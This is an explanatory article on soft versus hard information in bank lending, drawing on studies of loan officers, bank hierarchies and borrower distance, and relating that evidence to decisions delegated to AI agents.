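# Soft information loss when AI agents take over delegated decisions

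## Hard information, soft information and delegated decisions

Soft information is knowledge whose meaning depends on who gathered it and in what setting, which makes it hard to record, pass on or verify. The usual example is a lender's impression that a borrower is honest. Hard information, such as a payment history, consists of numbers or fixed facts that mean the same to anyone who reads them. Economists adopted the distinction to explain how banks organise their lending, and have since measured what happens when lenders move away from their borrowers, pass decisions up a hierarchy or automate them. AI agents, systems that make decisions or take actions on someone's behalf, raise the same problem in new settings, because the people who used to make those decisions relied partly on things they never wrote down.

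A single loan application can contain both hard and soft information. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) reproduces notes that employees of a large American credit union, a lender owned by its members, wrote about their customers. One note concerns a customer identified as M. His daughter had medical problems, his new insurer refused to cover her pre-existing condition, and he owed a large bill. He had overdrawn his account that morning. He expected a cheque the next day and his wages the following Friday, and he planned to start a second job paying another $1,500 a month. The loan officer disliked adding to his unsecured debt, but told M. that they trusted him and agreed to help.

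The overdraft, the bill, the pay dates and M.'s five years of membership all fit on a form. The second job is harder to classify. A form could record the $1,500, but on the day of the loan the job was still a plan, and its worth depended on whether M. carried it out. The officer's trust does not fit on a form. A colleague who had never spoken to M. could read the word "trust" and still not know how strong it was or what M. had done to earn it.

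In another case from the same files, the recorded facts conflicted with the officer's impression. P. had gone bankrupt and had her car repossessed, but she had a good income, and the officer believed in her and went "out on a limb". The credit union's guidelines recommended rejecting applicants with a credit score below 620 or debts too large for their income, but officers could depart from the guidelines if they wrote down why. Departing from a model's recommendation in this way is called an override.

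### Three tests of hardness

*Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2018), a survey of the field, describes three characteristics for testing how hard a piece of information is.

Hard and soft information differ partly in form. Hard information almost always comes as numbers, which computers can store and transmit easily. Soft information tends to come as text, such as opinions, rumours or a manager's account of future plans.

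Anyone can score a borrower's honesty from one to five, but the score is hard information only if its meaning does not depend on context. As Liberti and Petersen put it, "Your interpretation of a 3 must be the same as mine." A sales figure of $10 million meets this condition, but "trustworthy" does not, since two officers may mean different things by it and may have formed their views in different circumstances. A similar condition applies to contracts, because two parties can write a contract around a fact only if a court would interpret it as they do. A lender can produce records of punctual payment but cannot fully document honesty.

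The remaining test is whether one person can collect the information and another can decide on it. A borrower can type an income into a mortgage app without knowing how the lender will use it. An officer talking to M. often cannot say beforehand what to look for, and may see why a remark matters only when a decision comes up later. This makes the knowledge hard to catalogue, so the person who gathers soft information is often the person who decides. The economist Jeremy Stein built a theory of hierarchies on this link.

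Liberti and Petersen stress that these characteristics form a continuum, and they reproduce a rating form from an international bank that includes both harder and softer items. Loan officers use the form to grade companies in six columns from best to worst. For market position, the top column requires a share above 50% and the bottom one a share below 2%, so two officers with the same industry figures would seldom disagree. For the managers' ability to act decisively, the grades run from "Proven to be Very Strong" down to "Hopeless". The two middle columns have the same wording, "Good, but Untested", so an officer has to choose between them using criteria that aren't on the form. The bank then combines the result with a score built from hard information. Liberti and Petersen leave open whether the officers' grades improve the final rating.

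### Hardening and the first credit bureaus

That form is an example of hardening, which means turning soft information into a score, category or record that others can use, usually with some loss. Liberti and Petersen trace an early case to nineteenth-century America. Merchants commonly sold goods on credit, and they knew their customers as long as trade stayed local. Better transport and communications then brought orders from strangers. Bunk's *Rate the Room*, a book excerpt on early credit rating, recounts that Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant who had failed in the panic of 1837, founded the Mercantile Agency in 1841 to sell independent assessments of other firms. Harvard Library's *R.G. Dun & Company Credit Reports* describes the agency, later R.G. Dun and a forerunner of Dun & Bradstreet, as the first successful business of its kind.

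The agencies started with the same gossip that merchants had always used. Local lawyers, bankers and traders sent in facts and rumours about a firm, its owner's character and his family. The agencies turned these reports into two ratings, one for wealth and one for the ability and willingness to repay. A merchant far away could act on the ratings without meeting the customer or the informant. Subscribers who paid more could visit the agency's office and read the detailed report behind the rating.

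This arrangement allows a rough estimate of the loss. Carruthers and Cohen, whose research Liberti and Petersen cite, found that the private reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings did. Hardening may not explain the whole gap. The agencies may have been unable to put everything they knew into a rating, but they also had a commercial reason to hold some of it back, because customers could share a number more easily than a long report kept in a back office. The softer material also had faults. Critics charged that the agencies were open to honest error and malicious rumour, according to *Clarke has obtained Reports*, a historical study of the Dun ledgers, and firms had no right to see what their neighbours had reported about them.

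Lenders accept the loss because hard information is easy to process and keep. A credit committee has limited time for each file and needs a summary. Records also outlast the people who made them; one employee of M.'s credit union explained that without the notes, "if I leave, their information goes with me." Every loan decision reduces all that the lender knows to a yes or a no. Liberti and Petersen see little harm in this if the decision is the last step, but the loss matters more when others base later decisions on that answer. In a well-known model of crowd behaviour, people who see only their predecessors' choices, without the reasons, end up following them and ignoring what they know themselves.

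### Software that reads text

Soft information is often text, but a program's ability to process text does not by itself make that information hard. Liberti and Petersen explain in a footnote that computers already store every text file as numbers and that a program can always derive a score from one, so what matters is how much valuable information is lost in the process.

Early financial research lost a great deal of meaning when it turned text into numbers. Researchers counted positive and negative words, and their dictionaries would have classed a plain statement that the Dell company has 100 million shares outstanding as extremely positive, because "company", "share" and "outstanding" all counted as positive words. Campbell and colleagues count more carefully, measuring words such as "divorce" and "job", and phrases such as "I think", as a share of all the words in a loan officer's notes.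 This shows how much the officers wrote about a customer's life, but not whether the news was good. They regard the notes themselves as only partly hardened, since the officer who approves a loan still has to work out what a colleague meant.

Language models can read such notes in context, and this has improved default predictions. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, had ChatGPT interpret and rewrite loan officers' written assessments. Adding text to the usual structured data made the predictions significantly better, and ChatGPT's versions helped most. An earlier version of the study (2024) reports that the effect of important words depended heavily on their context, which a word count ignores. But the model worked from what an officer had already chosen to write, so it could not recover details the officer left out, such as the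 pause before M. mentioned the second job.

A score is not hard information just because a machine produced it. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT the same facts about a loan but instructs it to answer as the borrower, as a credit-risk expert or as a panel of four experts in discussion. The wording of such instructions can change a model's performance significantly. A "3" from one prompt may therefore mean something different from a "3" from another, so users of the score have the same problem as with the honesty index unless they hold the model and the prompt fixed.

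Language models also change what borrowers write. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite loan requests to sound clear and trustworthy. The requests had been posted in 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, an American website where individuals lent to one another. The researchers then trained a model to stand in for the lenders and measured how well it told good loans from bad, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

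| What the model lender used | Accuracy | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 74.1% | 14.4% |
| Structured data and original text | 75.0% | 23.9% |
| Structured data and rewritten text, lender unprepared | 74.2% | 14.5% |
| Structured data and rewritten text, lender retrained | 75.0% | 20.6% |

Rewriting removed nearly all of the text's predictive value, probably because the requests became more alike. It also raised the false positive rate from 6.8% to 15.1%. Retraining the model on rewritten requests restored part of the return, which Cong and colleagues attribute to heavier reliance on hard information. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures, because they define soft information as whatever text adds to structured data, and by that definition the retrained model recovered all of it. The exercise is also a simulation in which one language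 model rewrote every request from closely related prompts, and real borrowers would probably sound less alike. It still shows that text can lose its value as evidence while becoming easier to read.

### Whose information is missing

M.'s loan officer was deciding what to do with the credit union's money. The credit union was the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a decision is made, and the officer was its agent. An agent here is a human or machine that decides or acts for a principal, so an AI system that only gives advice is not an AI agent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, makes a similar distinction between models that produce content on request and systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human oversight.

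In the standard economic account of delegation, the agent knows something that the principal cannot see, such as how hard the agent is working, and the two want different things. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply this account to groups of AI agents in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets. A bank has this problem with its officers. It cannot check an officer's impression of trustworthiness, so it cannot easily tell good judgement from a favour to a friend. This gives banks one reason to prefer hard information even where it predicts less.

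The agent can also lack knowledge that the user has. Kolt discusses the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction specifies a sum and a deadline, but not which ways of making money the user would refuse, which steps need permission, or whether the agent may pass work to others. Even an agent that knew everything about online retail could get these wrong.

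Two kinds of information should be kept apart. Information about the case is what the decider knows about the other party or the situation, such as M.'s income, his daughter's illness and his candour on the telephone. Information about the principal is what the decider knows about the principal's wants, limits and circumstances. Liberti and Petersen make the same distinction when they discuss robo-advisers, programs that give investment advice. Such a program needs facts about the investments and about the investor, including the investor's tolerance for risk and knowledge of finance.

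A loan officer mainly gathers information about the case. It was comparatively easy to learn what the credit union wanted, because it issued guidelines and trained its staff. A personal AI agent often has the opposite problem. It can look up prices, terms and reviews in seconds, but it mainly lacks knowledge of the person it acts for. Human agents do not set a very high standard for knowing their clients. Research that Liberti and Petersen cite found that the mix of assets in clients' portfolios depended far more on which broker they had than on their own age, wealth or attitude to risk.

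Either body of knowledge may be partly tacit, meaning that a person acts on it but cannot fully put it into words. An officer may be unable to explain why they believed one borrower's story, and a client may recognise an unacceptable deal only when they see it.

The evidence from banking applies directly to information about the case but only by analogy to information about the principal, because the two are lost for different reasons. A borrower has a motive to shade the truth, and what a loan officer learns despite that may be partly lost before it reaches a distant decision-maker. A principal seldom has a reason to mislead his or her own agent and can usually be asked, but the agent may not know what to ask, and the principal may not be able to answer.

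### Four statistical terms

Nobody can observe soft information directly, so researchers rely on proxies, such as the distance between lender and borrower, and on a few standard measures.

In the credit union's records, loans with more soft words in the notes went bad less often overall. For loans approved on busy days, however, an increase of one standard deviation (the typical distance of values from their average) in the share of soft words raised the chance of a write-off by about a tenth of its 2.2% average. Officers seem to have read the same sort of notes less well when they were in a hurry.

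A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so an interest rate that goes from 6% to 6.25% has risen by 25 basis points.

A regression residual is the part of an outcome that a statistical model does not explain from the recorded facts. If a bank charges M. more than the model predicts from his file, the difference may reflect something the officer knew, but it may equally reflect a prejudice, a mistake or a fact missing from the data.

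Liberti and Petersen describe a randomised trial of credit scores with committees that approve small-business loans. In the trial, the scores let members spend less time on each file.

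## What a bank hierarchy does to a loan officer's knowledge

M.'s loan officer could act on an impression of trustworthiness because the officer also made the decision. Many banks separate these jobs: an officer meets the applicant and writes a report, and a manager, a committee or a program elsewhere decides. A bank that does this can lose soft information in two ways. The officer may be able to pass on only a weaker version of the impression. The officer may also stop forming careful impressions, since learning about a borrower takes effort and the officer has little reason to make that effort if no one will use the report.

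### What an impression is worth

Suppose a loan earns the bank 10 if the borrower repays and loses 60 if the borrower defaults. Among applicants with a certain credit score, 20% default. If the bank lent to all of them, it would earn an average of 8 per applicant from repaid loans and lose 12 on defaults, a net loss of 4. A bank that knows only the score should refuse them all.

Now suppose an officer meets each applicant and forms a favourable impression of 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default. If the bank lends only to applicants who make a favourable impression, it gains 7.2 per applicant on good loans and loses 3.6 on bad ones, for a net gain of 3.6. The officer still makes many mistakes, but the default rate among borrowers falls from 20% to about 8%. If meeting applicants and checking their stories costs 2 per applicant, the bank still gains 1.6.

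Next, the bank moves the decision to a distant manager, who misreads one report in ten, mistaking a favourable impression for an unfavourable one or the reverse. The value of the impression drops from 3.6 to 2.48. If the manager misreads one in five, it drops to 1.36, which no longer covers the cost of 2. The officer has worked as hard as before, and all of the loss comes from passing the information on.

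A manager who understands every report can do similar damage by ignoring some of them. Say the manager uses the officer's impression 40% of the time and otherwise follows the score and refuses. The impression is then worth 40% of 3.6, or 1.44, so an officer whose reward depends on the bank's results, and who bears the cost of 2, does better by not looking. The manager would have to use the reports at least 56% of the time to make looking worthwhile for the officer. Once the officer stops looking, the reports contain little of value, and the bank refuses everyone and loses the 1.6 per applicant it used to earn.

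An officer's impressions are not always worth gathering. If only 2% of applicants defaulted, lending to all of them would earn 8.6 each, while following the officer's impression would earn 8.46, because the officer would turn away too many applicants who would have repaid. American banks seem to adjust their effort to the stakes. In *Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle*, Howes and Weitzner used confidential regulatory data to measure the quality of banks' private risk assessments. The assessments improved as local economic conditions worsened, particularly for new loans, large loans and loans with higher expected losses.

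### Why officers stop looking

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) argues that hierarchy discourages people from gathering soft information. Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. If the officer runs an independent bank, he has money to lend and can act on what he learns about local businesses. If the bank belongs to a large group, someone higher up may decide that prospects look better in Tulsa and cut Little Rock's funds. The officer cannot prove what he knows to head office, so his research is wasted. He does less research because he foresees this.

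Stein's formal model has two divisions, each with a manager and two projects, and four units of capital to share among them. Each project has an even chance of being good or bad, and a manager who works harder is more likely to find out which. In the working paper's numerical example, one unit of capital returns 0.10 in a good project and 0.05 in a bad one, and two units in a good project return 0.19. If a manager has two units, this knowledge helps him only when one of his projects is good and the other is bad. He can then earn 0.19 by putting both units into the good project, instead of 0.15 by putting one into each. He has one project of each kind half the time, so his knowledge is worth 0.02 on average.

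The model then adds a chief executive who cannot judge single projects but sometimes learns that both projects in a division are good. If only one division is in that position, she moves all four units there, and the other manager has nothing left to invest, whatever he has found out. Even if the chief executive always learns about such divisions, the value of a manager's knowledge falls by only a quarter, to 0.015, but he responds by working less.

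Her transfers also do some good, so hierarchy may still be the better arrangement. With the same returns, Stein's formulas give a total of 0.34 for two separate firms with fully informed managers. A hierarchy would earn 0.3475 if its managers stayed fully informed, and 0.3175 if they gave up and learned nothing. Which arrangement is better therefore depends on how strongly managers react to losing control, which the model does not specify.

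When information is hard, a hierarchy increases managers' effort instead of reducing it. A manager who can prove that his projects are good can win more capital, so he reports good news and withholds bad news. The chief executive cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has found nothing. Because managers in the model like to control more capital, knowledge they can always prove is worth more than 0.27 to them, compared with 0.02 in an independent firm. Stein therefore expects large banks to do well in mortgages and credit cards, and poorly in small-business loans that depend on the owner's character.

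The same incentive can produce too much paperwork. When managers can harden information with extra effort, they may prefer weak evidence they can document to better evidence they cannot. Stein's example is a university department head who has already decided to offer someone a permanent post and collects outside letters only to persuade a dean.

Stein built on Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A well-informed boss picks whatever she prefers, but a boss who knows little about a proposal usually approves it, because she would probably choose worse on her own. Her subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

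Let E be the probability that the boss is informed, and b the subordinate's benefit from getting the project he likes best. The marginal value to him of a higher chance of becoming informed is (1 − E)b, because his knowledge matters only when the boss has none. If she formally hands him the decision, this becomes (1 − βE)b, where β is the fraction of b that he can expect from the project she would choose. Since β is at most 1, he has at least as much reason to gather information, and more if their preferences differ.

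An overloaded boss can be good for an organisation because she leaves her subordinates alone. Closer supervision helps when everyone already knows what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement, but it can discourage people whose job is to gather information. Aghion and Tirole apply this argument to both hard and soft information, and Stein objects that it cannot explain why large banks struggle with small-business loans in particular.

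### Five approval levels in Argentina

Stein cites evidence that small-business lending fell when large banks bought small ones, and that other local banks picked up many of the loans the merged banks dropped. Those loans were probably not all bad. He also cites a survey in which banks with more than $1 billion in assets relied mainly on financial statements, while smaller ones gave more weight to a borrower's character. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither shows whether officers at large banks gathered less information or their superiors ignored what they gathered.

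*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) uses the credit files of all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998, each with annual sales above $50 million. The bank's officers visited plants and interviewed managers before filling in the rating form described earlier. The files also held audited figures on debt, profits and size, which officers could not change.

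Before the officer began collecting information, the credit manual determined which of five levels would approve the loan. Officers themselves approved 27% of firms, at Level 1, and Level 2 approved another 37%. Liberti and Mian measured how the amount of approved credit varied with the grades the officer gave the firm and with the firm's audited figures. The table gives the change in log credit for a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

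| Information in the file | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's subjective grades | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Audited figures | −0.04 | 0.80 |

A value of 0.41 means about 50% more credit, and 0.80 means more than twice as much. Good grades therefore raised a firm's credit considerably at the lower levels but had almost no effect higher up. Audited figures had no separate effect at the lower levels. Liberti and Mian suggest that officers who expected to decide for themselves had already factored the accounts into their grades.

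The bank sent larger and more complicated loans to higher levels, and such loans might call for different evidence regardless of who decides. Liberti and Mian therefore compared firms handled by the same officer and allowed the weights to vary with every characteristic the manual used. The weight on subjective grades still fell by 0.68 at the higher levels, and the weight on audited figures rose by 0.82. This approach relies on cut-offs in the rules that send fairly similar firms to different levels. It is less reliable than random assignment, but it addresses the most obvious objection.

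The change came abruptly at Level 3, and location may explain why. Approvers at Level 2 always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while those at Levels 4 and 5 never did. At Level 3, 17 firms had an approver in the branch and 37 had one elsewhere. Approvers outside the branch gave audited figures 0.89 more weight and subjective grades 0.36 less. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.38, so the data from these 54 firms alone cannot establish that location reduced the weight given to grades.

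Other comparisons also suggest that approvers had trouble interpreting the grades. Judgements of management and competitive position lost more weight than items an approver could partly check, such as access to bank credit. The loss was smaller when the officer had at least seven years at the bank, perhaps because senior staff had learned to read that officer's reports. The experience result is fragile, since it is not statistically significant when the researchers split officers at the median instead.

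Liberti and Mian's evidence is more consistent with officers failing to pass information on than with their failing to gather it, though they do not claim to settle which occurred. Officers already gave up the decision at Level 2, yet their grades kept their weight there. For discouragement to explain this, officers would have to feel involved in decisions made down the corridor but not in those made across town.

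Approvers also seem to have ignored grades that they could have used. *How Does Organizational Form Matter?* (Liberti, 2005), an earlier study of the same bank, found that approvers at higher levels relied more on soft information when the accounts were unreliable, for example because they were out of date or the auditor had expressed reservations. The grades must therefore have kept some of their meaning as they passed up the hierarchy.

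These findings don't prove that the bank lost money. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels, but Argentina's 2001 economic crisis disrupted both measures, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### What happened when banks changed the rules

Banks that change who makes lending decisions offer a better test of whether authority affects effort. Liberti and Petersen cite later work by Liberti in which loan officers given more authority put more effort into collecting and using soft information.

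In 2002 and 2003, after China joined the World Trade Organization, many Chinese banks delegated lending decisions to individual loan officers. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) examined how well a bank's internal risk rating predicted the interest rates and later performance of loans. The rating predicted both better after the reform. An earlier version, *The Impact of Organizational and Incentive Structures on Soft Information* (2010), describes the source as loan-level data from a large state-owned bank.

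The ratings predicted loan performance better after the reform, which suggests that they contained more information. A change in how superiors read them would not explain this. But the reform also made individuals more accountable, so the improvement may not have come from authority alone. An officer who must answer for a bad loan has a reason to investigate more carefully and to stop inflating the borrower's rating.

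Qian and colleagues also found that the rating predicted both interest rates and loan outcomes better when the officer had worked longer with the branch president who approved the loan. Familiarity would help the president interpret the rating and set the interest rate accordingly. The closer link to outcomes suggests that officers also produced better ratings for presidents they knew, so the same working relationship may reduce both losses.

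Levine, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Communication within Banking Organizations and Small Business Lending*, studied what happens when headquarters and branch staff can meet more easily. They found that small-business lending increased in the branches' counties after new airline routes shortened the journey to headquarters. Aghion and Tirole's model allows for the opposite result, because easier visits also help headquarters investigate loans itself and overrule local staff, which could discourage loan officers. The benefit of talking in person evidently outweighed any such effect. The increase in lending does not show, however, that the banks chose borrowers more accurately.

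In India, a reorganisation affecting about 2,000 bank branches made some of them more hierarchical. Skrastins and Vig report in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* that greater hierarchy led to credit rationing, more standard contracts and worse loan performance. But hierarchical branches did better in places with high corruption, where rules that restrict an officer's discretion also restrict favours to friends.

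Even without corruption, discretion may do little to improve decisions. Liberti and Petersen cite several studies in which officers used their discretion and decisions got no better, including one of a German savings bank where discretionary approvals performed no differently from other loans. The officer's impression in the worked example is useful by assumption, but a real bank has to find out whether its officers' impressions are useful.

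### When the final decider is a model

If a bank keeps its loan officers but lets a model make the final decision using their grades, less information may be lost in transmission than when a distant manager decides. Managers learn slowly what a particular officer means by "good". A model with access to past grades and repayments could estimate how reliable each officer is, which may be roughly what managers in Argentina learned from knowing their officers for a long time. The model would still lack anything the officer left off the form, which a manager in the same branch could ask about.

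But officers would probably have less reason to gather information. In Aghion and Tirole's account, subordinates often have real authority because their bosses are too busy to examine every proposal. A model can process every file, so it never has to approve one unexamined. If it gives the officer's grades no weight, the 40% in the worked example becomes zero. Grades collected after officers stop gathering information would then predict little, and retraining the model on them would appear to confirm that ignoring them was right.

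The officer's knowledge matters less where recorded facts already predict repayment well. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a very well-informed principal should keep the decision, because a subordinate's initiative adds little. In the example, the bank loses nothing by ignoring its officer if the default rate is 2%, but it gives up a profitable group of borrowers if the rate is 20%.

Stein's chief executive discourages her managers because she cannot credibly commit to leaving their budgets alone. A bank could also use a model to make that kind of commitment. It could fix the weight that the model gives to officers' grades, or reserve certain cases for an officer's override, and tell officers in advance. Officers would have to trust the bank not to change the rule later, and they might exploit the rule. At one bank that Liberti and Petersen describe, officers kept re-entering applicants' details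 until the internal score qualified the loan for approval.

If the bank removes its loan officers, it loses soft information mainly at the gathering stage, because nobody is left to form an impression of the applicant. An AI agent that both interviewed applicants and decided on their loans would combine gathering and deciding again, as in Stein's example of an independent bank in Little Rock. The information would not have to be passed to head office, but the bank would still miss anything the interview failed to bring out.

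## Distance and in-person interviews at a large American bank

When the officer who meets an applicant also decides on the loan, no distant manager can misread the officer's report. The officer may still learn more about some applicants than others. In *Distance and Private Information in Lending*, Agarwal and Hauswald (2010) used all the loan applications that small firms made to a large American bank to test whether the bank knows more about firms close to its branches.

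Distance can serve as a proxy for soft information. A bank officer may pass a nearby shop every day and know some of its customers, but a firm thirty miles away is harder to get to know, even if its owner drives in and answers the same questions. In an earlier study, Agarwal and Hauswald also used a more direct measure of soft information, derived from a bank's own credit scores.

### The interview and the score adjustment

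The earlier study, *The Choice between Arm's-Length and Relationship Debt* (Agarwal and Hauswald, 2008), compares applications that small firms made online with applications they made in person at the branches of a large American bank. It covers January 2002 to April 2003 and describes in detail how the branches worked.

An owner or manager came to the branch with financial statements, tax records and a list of assets. The officer entered these into the bank's scoring model, together with reports from credit bureaus, and then interviewed the applicant at length. In up to 8% of cases, the branch invited the applicant back to discuss the firm's prospects or explain why the documents differed from the credit reports. The process, including the decision, usually took between four hours and a day.

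When branch staff thought an applicant deserved credit despite missing a requirement, such as a minimum level of profit, they could adjust the firm's internal score using a standard set of subjective criteria. They could also change the interest rate. Staff had to justify every departure from the bank's normal practice. Their pay and promotion depended on how their loans turned out, and the bank's risk managers monitored overrides closely.

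This arrangement gave officers most of the authority that Stein's theory recommends, while head office still received a number it could check. The adjustment hardened an officer's impression by turning it into points on a scale from 0 to 1,850. The bank estimated from surveys of its officers that 20% to 30% of a branch applicant's final score came from subjective information.

### Estimating what the bank knew privately

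The final score combined the officer's adjustment with everything else the bank knew. To isolate the bank's private information, Agarwal and Hauswald regressed this score on a public credit score that rival lenders could also obtain. For branch applicants, the public score explained 71% of the variation in the bank's score. The researchers treated the residual, the part of the bank's score that the regression did not predict, as the bank's private assessment. If the bank gave a firm 980 when the regression predicted 900, for example, it evidently thought better of the firm than the public record would justify.

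In branches, the private assessment had almost five times as much effect on the chance of a loan offer as the public score did. Firms closer to a branch were also more likely to get an offer, even though the median branch applicant was less than 3 miles away and the average was 10. Agarwal and Hauswald (2010) conclude that being close to a borrower helps a bank collect soft information and that this advantage shrinks with distance.

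The 2008 results support this only in part. Distance still affected the chance of an offer after the researchers accounted for the private assessment, so either the score missed some of what officers knew or distance mattered for other reasons too. Loans to more distant firms were also not significantly more likely to go bad, though one might expect them to be if the bank knew less about those firms. The bank may have made up for knowing less by being more cautious.

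### Private information can also be hard

The residual may contain more than the officer's judgement. A bank that holds a firm's current account can see the balance every day and knows whether the firm repaid earlier loans on time. These facts are private because rival lenders cannot see them, but they are hard information, which a computer can use without an interview.

The online applications provide a test of whether the residual consisted mostly of officers' judgement, because online applicants never spoke to an officer and nobody adjusted their scores. If it did, the public score should have explained nearly all of the variation in online scores, but it explained only 67%, less than in the branches. The remaining third presumably reflected the bank's own records, the figures that applicants supplied and the way the bank's formula weighed them.

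Agarwal and Hauswald thought the 71% confirmed the bank's estimate that up to 30% of the score was subjective. But the same reasoning applied to the online figure would make a third of an online score subjective too, which undermines their interpretation.

Comparing the two residuals gives a better idea of what officers added. The standard deviation of the residual was 0.63 in branches and 0.50 online, so the variances were about 0.40 and 0.25. If hard private data varied equally in both groups and was uncorrelated with officers' adjustments, it would account for about 62% of the variance in the branch residual, and officers' judgement for the other 38%. The officers' share may be smaller still, because the bank had more records on its branch applicants. About 30% of them had a broad existing relationship with the bank, compared with 20% of online applicants.

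Some of the residual may not be private information. Any lender who asks for a firm's tax return can read it, for example, but its contents might not show up in a public credit score. Agarwal and Hauswald's regression cannot separate what one lender knows from what all lenders know but researchers cannot observe. Darmouni (2020), in *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch*, uses shocks to particular banks to separate the two in the market for syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to large companies.

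Still, in the 2008 study, a better private assessment had about 15 times as much effect on the chance of an offer in a branch as it did online, so officers probably did add something. But the online result is puzzling. The bank supposedly based online decisions on its internal score, which included the private assessment, so that assessment should have had a clear effect on online offers too.

### Why nearby firms paid more

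Other things being equal, firms near a branch got credit more readily than distant ones but paid higher interest rates. Agarwal and Hauswald attribute this to the bank's strategic use of private information. The bank knew which nearby firms were good risks and its rivals did not, so it could charge those firms more without losing them.

The earlier worked example shows how this can happen. The bank lost 60 on each default, and about 8% of the applicants who made a favourable impression on the officer defaulted, so it needed to earn only 5 per repaid loan to break even on them. A rival that knew only the credit score would face the full default rate of 20% and need 15. The first bank could therefore charge its favoured applicants almost 15 before such a rival could profitably undercut it.

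The rival's position is even worse if the first bank matches any competing offer to a firm it likes, because the rival is then left with the firms that the officer distrusted. In the example, 64% of those firms default. The rival would have to earn 105 on each repaid loan to break even, so it does better not to bid.

There are signs of this problem in the data. Among applicants who turned down a branch offer and borrowed elsewhere, 5.8% later defaulted, while 2.7% of the branch borrowers who stayed fell 60 days behind on payments, the bank's definition of a non-performing loan. Darmouni also found that companies looking for a new lender were worse risks than average, because lenders use what they know to decide which relationships to end. That effect was too small to explain the collapse in syndicated lending during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, so a lender's private knowledge may matter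 less for large companies.

A business owner cannot take a loan officer's good opinion to another bank, but every lender can see a public credit score. In the online study, a high score did more than any other factor to make applicants decline the bank's offer and borrow elsewhere. The firms most exposed to high loan prices are therefore those whose quality only their own bank can see.

Soft information can help the principal at the customer's expense in this way. The officer works for the bank, and understanding the customer better lets the bank set a more profitable price. The customer may still be better off than without the officer, since in the example a bank that knew only the score would refuse everyone. But a borrower who makes a good impression would pay less if every lender knew what the officer knows.

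### Other reasons for the higher price

Part of the extra charge may cover the cost of the interview. In the example, assessing each applicant costs 2, or about 2.8 per repaid loan, so the bank needs 7.8 to break even instead of 5. This could explain why branch loans cost more than online ones. It is a poor explanation for higher prices near the branch, because interviewing a nearby applicant should not cost more than interviewing a distant one.

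Travel time is another explanation. A firm near the branch saves time by using it, and the bank can charge for that convenience without knowing anything special about the firm. *The Causal Impact of Distance on Bank Lending* (Herpfer, Mjøs and Schmidt, 2023) examines corporate loans in Norway, using infrastructure improvements as outside shocks to travel time. These shocks provide stronger evidence about distance than a comparison of near and far firms, which may differ in other ways.

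Shorter journeys to a bank made firms more likely to start borrowing from it. But banks raised interest rates in existing relationships, especially where they had more bargaining power. When travel to competing banks became quicker, the effects reversed. Herpfer and colleagues interpret this pattern as banks taking part of the savings from lower transaction costs. Their results confirm that proximity can raise a borrower's interest rate, but their explanation does not require the bank to have learned anything about the borrower. Lenders that relied more on technology were not sensitive to changes in distance.

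One result in the 2008 study favours Agarwal and Hauswald's own explanation over travel costs. In their model of branch interest rates, distance was no longer statistically significant once they added credit scores. But the estimated effect fell by only a little under half and became much less precise, so there could still be a travel effect. Before the researchers added the scores, online borrowers also paid less the further they were from the bank's processing centre. Nobody visited that centre, so distance may partly have reflected other differences between places.

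Other researchers have found the reverse pattern. In *Do Banks Price Discriminate Spatially?*, Bellucci, Borisov and Zazzaro report that small firms' interest rates rose with distance from their bank and fell with distance from its competitors. In *Does Distance Still Matter?*, Hampole, Jørring and Monteiro (2025) examined nearly all American mortgage applications from 1994 to 2023 and found that local borrowers paid lower rates and fees. Local borrowers were also less likely to fall behind on their payments, even after the researchers controlled for recorded measures of credit risk.

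Both patterns can arise because a bank knows nearby borrowers better. The bank may charge distant borrowers more because it is less sure of them, or charge nearby borrowers more because rivals are less sure of them. The second effect requires rivals to be at a real disadvantage. Mortgage lenders can all see an applicant's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, which may explain why the second effect does not dominate in mortgage lending.

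### Applicants who never met an officer

Online applicants submitted the same kinds of information through a website. The bank checked it against credit reports and computed a score, but did not follow up on discrepancies. This process nearly removed the loan officer while leaving the bank and its lending standards unchanged. The figures below come from Agarwal and Hauswald's online study.

| | Online | Branch |
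|---|---|---|
| Applications | 7,945 | 25,910 |
| Applicants who received an offer | 39% | 51% |
| Average cost of the loan offered, including fees | 6.91% | 8.46% |
| Offers declined in favour of another lender | 13.4% | 7.0% |
| Loans 60 days overdue within 18 months | about 3.5% | 2.7% |

After adjusting for firm and loan characteristics, the researchers estimated that applying online reduced the probability of an offer by up to 11.2 percentage points and the cost of the loan by up to 138 basis points. On the average loan offered in a branch, about $46,600, a reduction of 138 basis points saves the firm roughly $640 a year if it borrows the full amount.

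The branches approved more applicants and had fewer late payers, as one would expect if the interviews produced useful information. But firms chose whether to apply online or at a branch. Online applicants had been in business for an average of 64 months, compared with 104 months for branch applicants, and they had lower incomes and offered less collateral. The researchers controlled for these differences, but firms may also have differed in ways the bank did not record, since owners with complicated circumstances to explain had a good reason to visit a branch.

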